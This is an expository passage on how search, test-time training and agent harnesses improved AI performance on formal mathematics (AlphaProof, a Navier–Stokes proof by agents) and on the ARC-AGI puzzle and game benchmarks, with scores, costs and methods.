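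For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again at run time. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. AlphaProof then trains a copy of its network on these variants and the original problem, using the same reinforcement learning. This is a form of test-time training, which other researchers have used on visual puzzles.

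The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets that DeepMind kept out of training. One contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The other contains problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The times are averages, converted to time on a single chip.

| Computing time per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
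|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Using 360 times as much search solved about another 11 per cent of the problems. Training on variants solved roughly another 15 per cent but took much more computation. Much of the network's ability came from its general training. Once fully trained, it solved about 30 per cent of the Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more.

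At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested 500 answers to each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong suggestions for the first problem and 98 per cent for the second, but only 7 per cent for the sixth. It then proved the results for all three problems, including the sixth, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem.

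AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past Olympiad problems, where it solved 20.3 per cent even with training on variants, compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Human contestants have nine hours in total, so the comparison favours the systems.

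### Gold medals without Lean

A year later, general language models did better without a formal checker. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their system had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Both systems worked from the same problem statements as the contestants, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was in combinatorics. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

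Google's entry was a version of Gemini, so it was less specialised than AlphaProof, but it still searched by following several lines of reasoning at once. Google had also prepared it for the contest by giving it a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems.

These results are hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's claim that language models can't judge their own reasoning. Without Lean, the models had to notice their own mistakes before submitting a proof, and they evidently did so well enough on five problems. But their proofs came with no guarantee of correctness. Lean had checked AlphaProof's proofs before any person saw them, while graders had to look for mistakes in the 2025 proofs line by line. Checking by hand is manageable for six school problems, but much harder for a research proof that runs to hundreds of pages.

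### The Navier–Stokes agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while its energy stays finite.

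OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that began on 1 September, using an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages, and varied the version of each problem between groups. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

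OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts.

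OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to a newer version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

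The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes company executives as putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Credit for the result is disputed. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

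OpenAI explains how it divided the agents into groups, but not how the 10,000 in the winning group shared out the work or decided which of one another's intermediate claims to trust. Lean appears in the account only after the agents had found the proof, so it may have played no part in the search. If so, the agents' own judgement was reliable enough to guide them through a very long argument, and Lean only confirmed the finished proof, whereas in AlphaProof it tested every step.

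It is also unclear how much of the success came from search and how much from training. OpenAI hasn't published what the model was trained on, or how a single agent or a weaker model would have done with the same number of tokens. The Euler result shows that the agents could build on a solution to a simpler problem. AlphaProof uses variants of a problem for the same purpose, but it learns from them by changing the network's weights, while OpenAI put the Euler solution in the prompt. OpenAI's staff also made some of the important choices, including which problems to set and when to concentrate on one.

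### Where feedback is slow or disputed

A search over legal strategies can't try each one in court and compare the verdicts, so it usually relies on a person or a language model to score them.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. In a second test of Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph had to end with a given, randomly chosen sentence. GPT-4 drafted five plans and voted for the best before writing. It scored the resulting passages as more coherent than those it wrote directly, and some of the paper's authors also found them more coherent in blind comparisons. But coherence has no agreed measure, and GPT-4 was judging the results of a search it had guided. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar objection, though they accept that language models can be useful critics of style.

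A wide search can make an unreliable judge's mistakes more harmful. The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one was scored too high. OpenAI had the same problem with InstructGPT's reward model. A search for persuasive legal arguments could go wrong in the same way, by finding arguments that score highly without being persuasive.

Some parts of such work allow a firm check. A program can confirm that a cited case exists or that the figures in a contract add up, and an agent can safely search over those parts. Simulators make more work checkable, for example in engineering, but any error in the simulator can make it accept wrong answers. When each real test takes weeks, as in much of biology, nobody can try 10,000 candidates, so the first few proposals have to be good. The result then depends more on what the model learned in training.

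Parts of mathematics have the same difficulty. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research also involves inventing new ones and judging which are interesting. Lean can't check whether a new concept is interesting. The Navier–Stokes agents didn't have to make that kind of judgement either, because mathematicians had already agreed that the question mattered and had written down exactly what would count as an answer.

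## Abstract puzzles: training a model anew for each problem

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees only a few examples and has to work out the rule behind them, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents started from an exact statement of the problem. Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside the definition of intelligence described earlier. Developers have since tackled the puzzles mainly in two ways. Some retrain a model on each puzzle, much as AlphaProof trained on variants of a hard theorem. Others have a language model write programs and test them on the examples.

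### What a puzzle asks for

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the puzzle format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle has two or more example pairs, usually about three, and each pair has an input grid and an output grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the matching output grid with every cell correct.

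Here is a small made-up puzzle in which every grid has three rows of five cells, all black unless mentioned. In the first example, the middle row starts with a blue cell, and in the output the whole row is blue. In the second example, the top row starts with a red cell and has a grey cell in fourth place. In the output, the first three cells of that row are red and the other two are unchanged. The test grid has a green cell at the start of the bottom row and a grey one in third place. The rule seems to be that a colour spreads to the right until it meets grey, so the bottom row should become two green cells, the grey cell and two black cells. Someone who had seen only the first example would have filled the whole row with green.

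Chollet designed the puzzles so that practice would help little. People wrote each one by hand with its own rule, so solving one doesn't give the answer to the next. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas children have by about age four, such as objects and counting. The official tests use hidden puzzles. The design worked at first, as no deep-learning entry scored above 1 per cent in the first contest, in 2020, and GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles when asked directly. Two people who tried the hidden set scored 97 and 98 per cent.

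ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Several rules may act at once, or a legend inside the grid may define what a symbol means. Each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained volunteers. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the contests, decides the winners using 120 private puzzles. It uses another 120, the semi-private set, for interim standings and for testing commercial models, so some of these may have leaked to the companies that own the models.

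### Updating the weights on one puzzle

Three example pairs are very little to train on, but a program can make more from them. If we rotate every grid in the small puzzle 90 degrees clockwise, the colours spread downwards instead of to the right. If we swap grey and pink everywhere, pink stops the spread instead of grey. Each version is a consistent puzzle, and we know the answers to its examples.

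Test-time training uses these versions as practice. It hides one example's output and trains the model to predict it from the remaining examples. In symbols, it lowers

loss(θ) = −Σ_g Σ_i log p_θ( g(y_i) | g(x_i), g(D_i) )

Here x_i and y_i are the input and output of example i, D_i is the set of other examples, and θ is the weights being trained. Each g is one way to rotate, reflect or recolour the whole puzzle. The model then produces an output for the real test grid, and the solver discards the new weights before the next puzzle.

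A team led by Ekin Akyürek at MIT reported in 2024 that training a model anew for each puzzle made it up to six times as accurate on ARC-AGI-1 as the same kind of model without this training. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, and 61.9 per cent when the team combined it with a system that wrote programs. The method worked well only if the model had first trained on similar puzzles.

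The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, used the same approach, and the 2025 winner, NVARC, built on their design. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, set out NVARC's procedure step by step:

1. Make 128 versions of the puzzle's examples, using the eight ways of turning and reflecting a grid and 16 recolourings of each.
2. Train a fresh set of added weights on all 128 once, leaving the original 4 billion weights fixed. This takes between 3 and 15 minutes.
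3. Show the model the test grid in 16 versions. For each, build the answer cell by cell, and drop any partial answer once its probability falls to 0.2 or below. At most four complete answers can survive in one version, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.
4. Turn the surviving answers back to the original position and colours, then have the model rate each one in eight new versions.
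5. Submit the two answers with the highest scores.

The score of an answer y is

score(y) = h(y) − mean[ −log p(y) ]

where h(y) is the number of times the search found y and the mean is over the eight new versions. An answer that the search found 11 times, with a mean of 0.4, scores 10.6. One that it found three times, with a mean of 1.9, scores 1.1. Nothing can check the answer to the test grid itself, so the procedure relies on agreement. An answer that holds up when the puzzle is upside down and in other colours probably follows from the rule.

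Before NVARC's model attempted any hidden puzzles, the two NVIDIA researchers who built it trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90 per cent of them artificial. This was far more training than a child gets from looking at three examples.

At the other extreme, CompressARC has no training before it sees a puzzle. It starts with 76,000 random weights and adjusts them on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the grids. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on an ordinary graphics card, but only about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the public training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles together. The network scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.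 A system can therefore learn a fair number of the simpler rules with almost no prior knowledge, but the harder puzzles seem to need either more of it or a better way of learning.

### Writing programs and testing them

The other approach keeps the language model's weights fixed. The model writes a program that might turn each input into its output, and a computer runs it on the examples. If the program gets any example wrong, it can't be the rule, and the model can look at the wrong output and revise the program.

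Ryan Greenblatt's system of June 2024 had GPT-4o write and revise thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. It scored 43 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $40,000. Jeremy Berman's system, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, reached 53.6 per cent that December for $2,900. Its evolutionary search kept the programs that did best on the examples and asked the model to improve on them in the next generation. At the time, the best language models scored only 18 per cent when they answered directly, so most of each score came from search.

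Reproducing the examples is weaker evidence that a program is correct than passing Lean is for a proof. In the small puzzle, a program could paint the first three cells of any row that contains grey and the whole of any other row. It would reproduce both examples but paint over the grey cell in the test grid. A third example with grey in another place would rule this program out, but the solver can't get one. The second attempt helps because the solver can submit the answers of two programs that disagree.

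In 2025 Berman switched from Python programs to instructions in plain English. Some rules, such as "complete the damaged pattern", are easy to describe but awkward to code. But a language model has to carry out the instructions, and it may make mistakes. Berman reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the new system scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It also used a newer model, Grok-4, so the change of language explains only part of the improvement.

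Eric Pang kept Python but saved useful programs in a library that the model could use on later puzzles. Such a library lets a solver reuse earlier work without changing any weights. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives Pang's score as 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2 the system scored 26.0 per cent. Based on the leaderboard's totals, that run cost about $4 a puzzle and Berman's about $30.

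Search of this kind can raise a strong model's score considerably. The company Poetiq built a harness that has a model write code, run it and fix its errors, then combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In February 2026 another search system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), reached 72.9 per cent at $38.99 a puzzle.

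Search may find few good solutions when the model is weaker. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on program writing for ARC-AGI-2 that ended with a score of 1.67 per cent. Kambhampati's planning checkers had the same problem with disguised Blocksworld.

### The refinement loop

Chollet and colleagues call the "refinement loop" the main theme of 2025. They define it as a process, run separately for each task, that repeatedly makes a program or model slightly better using a feedback signal. Program search fits this definition easily, since the failed examples are the feedback. Test-time training fits if we treat the network's weights as the program. The feedback is then the error on the hidden outputs, and each update changes the weights slightly.

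They extend the idea to reasoning models, which test a rule in their written reasoning and try another if it doesn't fit. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The term is broad and covers methods that differ in practice. A person can read a Python program and run it to check whether it reproduces an example. Retrained weights can capture a rule that is hard to put into code, but nobody can inspect them to see which rule they follow.

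The loop also doesn't remove the need for practice. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning still depends on what a model already knows, and that refinement helps only if the underlying model knows enough about the field. They expect a kind of task to be reliably automatable when the model has this knowledge and something can check the results. Poetiq's harness meets both conditions on ARC, but it was built for these puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an objection that the harness might not help with real work. Poetiq answered that the puzzle solver is specialised but the system used to build it is general.

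### o3 and the public puzzles

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at about $200 a puzzle. With roughly 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent. GPT-3 had scored zero four years earlier, and many people took o3's scores as evidence that a language model could now adapt to unfamiliar problems.

OpenAI then confirmed that it had trained the tested model on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. Critics objected that this was the kind of preparation the benchmark was supposed to rule out. Defenders replied that the training puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic ideas, and that the test puzzles were still hidden. ARC Prize had not tested a version without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure the effect of that training.

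OpenAI said it had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC puzzles. The model scored 41 per cent on its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent on its medium one. But it was also a smaller model, so the drop may not be due only to the lack of direct training on the puzzles.

Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model further on about 1,150 published puzzles, and its average score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent. If o3 gained about as much from training on published puzzles, it would still have scored above 70 per cent without that training. This comparison is rough, because NVARC's model had already been trained on similar puzzles and o3 may have had more to gain from its first few hundred.

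Later models can be familiar with the format without deliberate training on it. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the benchmark's standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Keeping puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from learning what sort of rule people tend to put in such puzzles.

### From 24 to 91 per cent

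The contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, limit computing much more tightly. An entry runs without internet access on four mid-range graphics processors and has at most 12 hours to solve all 240 hidden puzzles. These rules exclude commercial models such as GPT and Claude. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03 per cent on the private set, spending $0.20 a puzzle. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won with 91.25 per cent. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent target.

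Other entries under the same limits help explain how such a large improvement was possible. The table gives Nguyen and Trinh's results on the semi-private set.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, no test-time training or cell-by-cell search | 10.4 |
| The same model with both | 29.0 |
| The same, after further practice on published puzzles | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, early set-up | 26.8 |
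| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned and with an improved procedure | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger reasoning model, with a tool for checking programs | 56.7 |

Test-time training and search together nearly tripled the small model's score, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The first row also used a second model to choose the answers. The two Qwen models scored far higher than the small model's best result without training on individual puzzles.

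Reasoning accounts for much of Qwen3.8-27B's score. When ARC Prize tested the model without a time limit, it solved 1.5 per cent of the puzzles with reasoning switched off, 22.8 per cent at the low setting and 42.4 per cent at the highest. The weights were the same each time, so the extra points came from computation at run time, using habits the model had learned in training. Most of the rise from 26.8 to 44.0 per cent in the table came from the improved procedure, which divided the 12 hours better and had the model write a program that could be checked against the examples. This brought the score about level with the 42.4 per cent achieved without a time limit.

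How a team uses a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 87.22 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, using several agents to write and test programs and another to revise their answers. Nguyen and Trinh scored 30 points lower with the same model, though the teams also compressed it differently to fit the hardware.

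These comparisons suggest that a stronger starting model and better search at run time explain most of the progress since NVARC, and that retraining on each puzzle is no longer essential for a high score. They don't show how much each factor contributed to Chen's score of 91.25 per cent. Retraining is still useful for small models. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent in 2026, more than the 2025 winner.

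Search without a neural network also does better than one might expect. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules using built-in ideas about shapes and patterns. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with NVARC's solver, it scored 31.53 per cent on Kaggle, only slightly above the 29 per cent that NVARC's solver averages alone. Repeated runs of the same system often differ by a couple of points.

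More training on artificial puzzles did not improve results on real ones in Nguyen and Trinh's tests. They trained a version of NVARC's model mainly on 36,000 computer-generated puzzles. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator rose from 5.8 to 61.7 per cent, but its score on a sample of real puzzles fell from nine correct answers out of 47 to eight. A more varied collection of nearly 96,000 puzzles, built from 12,000 different rules, didn't help either. Every grid in that collection had a colour key in the same form, whereas each real puzzle has a new kind of key.

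It is harder to say how much practice the Qwen models had. Before Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned it, Qwen3.8-27B could already solve 89.1 per cent of the published ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, which have been online long enough that its training data may include them. It scored much lower on the hidden puzzles, partly because they are harder, so the gap doesn't show how much it had memorised. The 2026 scores show that open models can find new rules in a familiar format. The successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with games that have no stated rules or goal.

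## Unfamiliar games: exploration, world models and the part played by the harness

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, an agent plays simple video games that come with no instructions or stated goal. It must find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, whereas a static ARC puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes. The best language models scored below 1 per cent at first, and six months later one scored 99.9 per cent. Much of the argument about that result concerns the harness, because it controls what a model remembers from one move to the next.

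### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games. Each one shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

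The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols in the games, and tried to make each game different from the others. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden, with 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its contest. The hidden games are harder, and most of their rules differ from those of the public games, so studying the public games helps less.

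Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

Completing a game isn't enough for a high score, because the foundation also counts actions. In a preview contest, the winning program worked by brute force, trying actions that changed something on the screen. It did badly once the organisers began to score efficiency, as its developer told the podcaster Tim Scarfe. The score for one level is

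S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

where a_l is the number of actions the agent took on level l and h_l is the number taken by roughly the middle player among the people who finished that level. If that player needed 20 actions and the agent needed 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. Squaring makes waste expensive. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 per cent.

Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the agent finishes the first k, its score for the game is

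E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S_1 + 2·S_2 + … + k·S_k) / (1 + … + n) )

In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. If an agent matches the human action count on the first level, takes 40 actions to the human's 20 on the second and 40 to the human's 30 on the third, and gets no further, its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.5625. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5625)/15, or 21 per cent. An agent that finishes only the first three levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

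The printed formula also squares the 1.15 cap, which would allow a score of up to 132 per cent on a level. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. The difference affects only levels where an agent clearly beats people.

Reasoning and running code do not count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing the level at that point would score only 4 per cent.

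### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 misread the games

At launch, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models scored lower, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of these two models' play, along with their reasoning, and described three common failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

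In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a target picture in the corner by turning a container to the right position and then pouring paint from it. Within six steps, Opus had seen that one key turned the container and another poured, but it never worked out that it should use them together to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

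Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing ideas from Breakout. Elsewhere the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. People also compare new games with old ones, and it is a sensible way to begin, but the models built a complete theory of how to play from a slight visual resemblance.

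Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus wrongly inferred that a click teleported the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to it. In the game ar25, which involves mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then guessed at four other games instead of using it.

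These findings come from the public games. Coding agents first reviewed the recordings, and people then checked the results. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that asked the model to describe its thinking. The analysis explains individual failures well, but it can't show how common each kind was on the hidden games.

Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Chollet, the benchmark's designer, told Fast Company Middle East that models were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so were lost in a game unlike any they had played, whereas "a human is never lost".

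### Writing the rules as a program

A world model is a representation of how a setting works that can predict what an action will do. Several teams had language models write their world models as ordinary code. In a game where pressing a key moves a blue square one cell to the right, for example, the agent writes a function that takes the current grid and the key and returns the next grid. If the square then meets a grey cell and doesn't move, the prediction was wrong. The agent adds a rule that grey blocks movement and checks that the new program reproduces every move so far.

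Once the program predicts well, the agent can use it to plan. With four keys there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten moves. A computer can try them all in the program, and the agent then plays only a sequence that works. Only those ten moves count towards the benchmark score. AlphaZero also searched through simulated moves, but its developers gave it the rules of chess, whereas this agent has to discover the rules before it can search.

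Writing code also makes it harder to rely on a vague theory. To write a program for ka59, Opus would have had to specify what every click did to the grid, which might have shown on the first level that the teleporting theory was wrong.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They divide the problem of learning a game into deciding which coloured cells form objects worth tracking and finding out how each action changes those objects. Without any change to its weights, the model writes its answer to both as a program, tests the program against the recorded moves, uses it to plan, and revises it when the game behaves unexpectedly.

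With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the 25 public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, it scored 95.35 per cent, compared with 13.33 per cent for Sol in ARC Prize's own test. If Schema scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. These reruns make the scores a little too high as a measure of a first encounter with a game, but they can't explain a rise from 13 to 95 per cent.

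*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a similar jump with a different harness. The agent has to state what it expects to happen each time it submits a batch of moves, so every batch also tests a prediction. With this harness, Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the public games.

Most of the other high scores on ARC Prize's community leaderboard also come from agents that check their theories against recorded play. One of them, Retrodict, scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $654. A proposed rule must account for the whole recorded history before the agent may make another move. Another agent, baseline1, scored 99.0 per cent at a cost of $400.

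However, writing a game's rules as a program does not guarantee success. DreamTeam, which had six agents building one program together, scored 38.1 per cent in May at a cost of $18,000. Polyphony, which also writes and verifies a program for each game, scored 19.8 per cent in July. In ARC Prize's own trial of general-purpose tools, an agent with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2 per cent. The entries used different language models, so the leaderboard can't be used to measure how much each design contributed. The before-and-after results with Sol are better evidence, since only the harness changed.

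### Public games and hidden games

The teams reported all these harness scores themselves, and all are from the public games. ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress, because anyone who builds a harness can look at the games first. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public set by replaying human moves.

A developer can also accidentally build knowledge of the games into a harness, through the choice of tools or the wording of a prompt. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of TR87 but stayed at 0 on BP35. The model could evidently read the grid and use the controls once the harness supplied a suitable strategy, but that strategy did not suit every game.

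The Kaggle contest tests these ideas more strictly because it uses hidden games and bars internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, won with a score of 72.56 per cent. In June it had won an interim prize with The Duck, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, The Duck treats each game as a coding problem and turns the game's state into Python variables, much as a Recursive Language Model does with a long document.

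Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model behind his ARC-AGI-2 result. Each agent tries a short batch of actions to test an idea about the rules. It then saves files listing the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out, along with any scripts it might reuse. When the early part of a long game no longer fits in its context, the agent can use these files to continue from what it had learned.

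The entry trains no weights on the test games and has no separately learned way of exploring. It keeps everything it learns about a game in its context or its files. But earlier practice played a part. Frieder's software recorded agents at work, and the team could use the recordings for further training. After six of its nine hours, one of the submissions selected for the ARC-AGI-3 contest switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices rather than any one component. The result therefore supports the claim that an agent can learn a new game without changing its weights, but not the claim that training for this kind of work is unnecessary.

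### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

The harness also mattered in ARC Prize's own tests. Its standard harness gives every model the same short prompt, telling it to win the game and reply with an action. The visible reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games with this harness. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to information that the standard harness discarded. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.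 Sol could therefore see its past actions but not its reasons for them, and eventually it could no longer see its early moves.

OpenAI changed the setup to keep Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise long conversations instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game that Opus 4.7 had failed.

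ARC Prize then adopted a second harness with these features, the provider adapter. It used both harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal, and the one for Claude Opus 5 comes from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

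| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | about 30 (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

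Human players are still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it plays. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured parts, it invented a shorthand for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and kept a list of which screen position performed which operation. In another game it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. These notes amount to a small symbolic world model, although Astra wrote them for its own use and not as a program to run.

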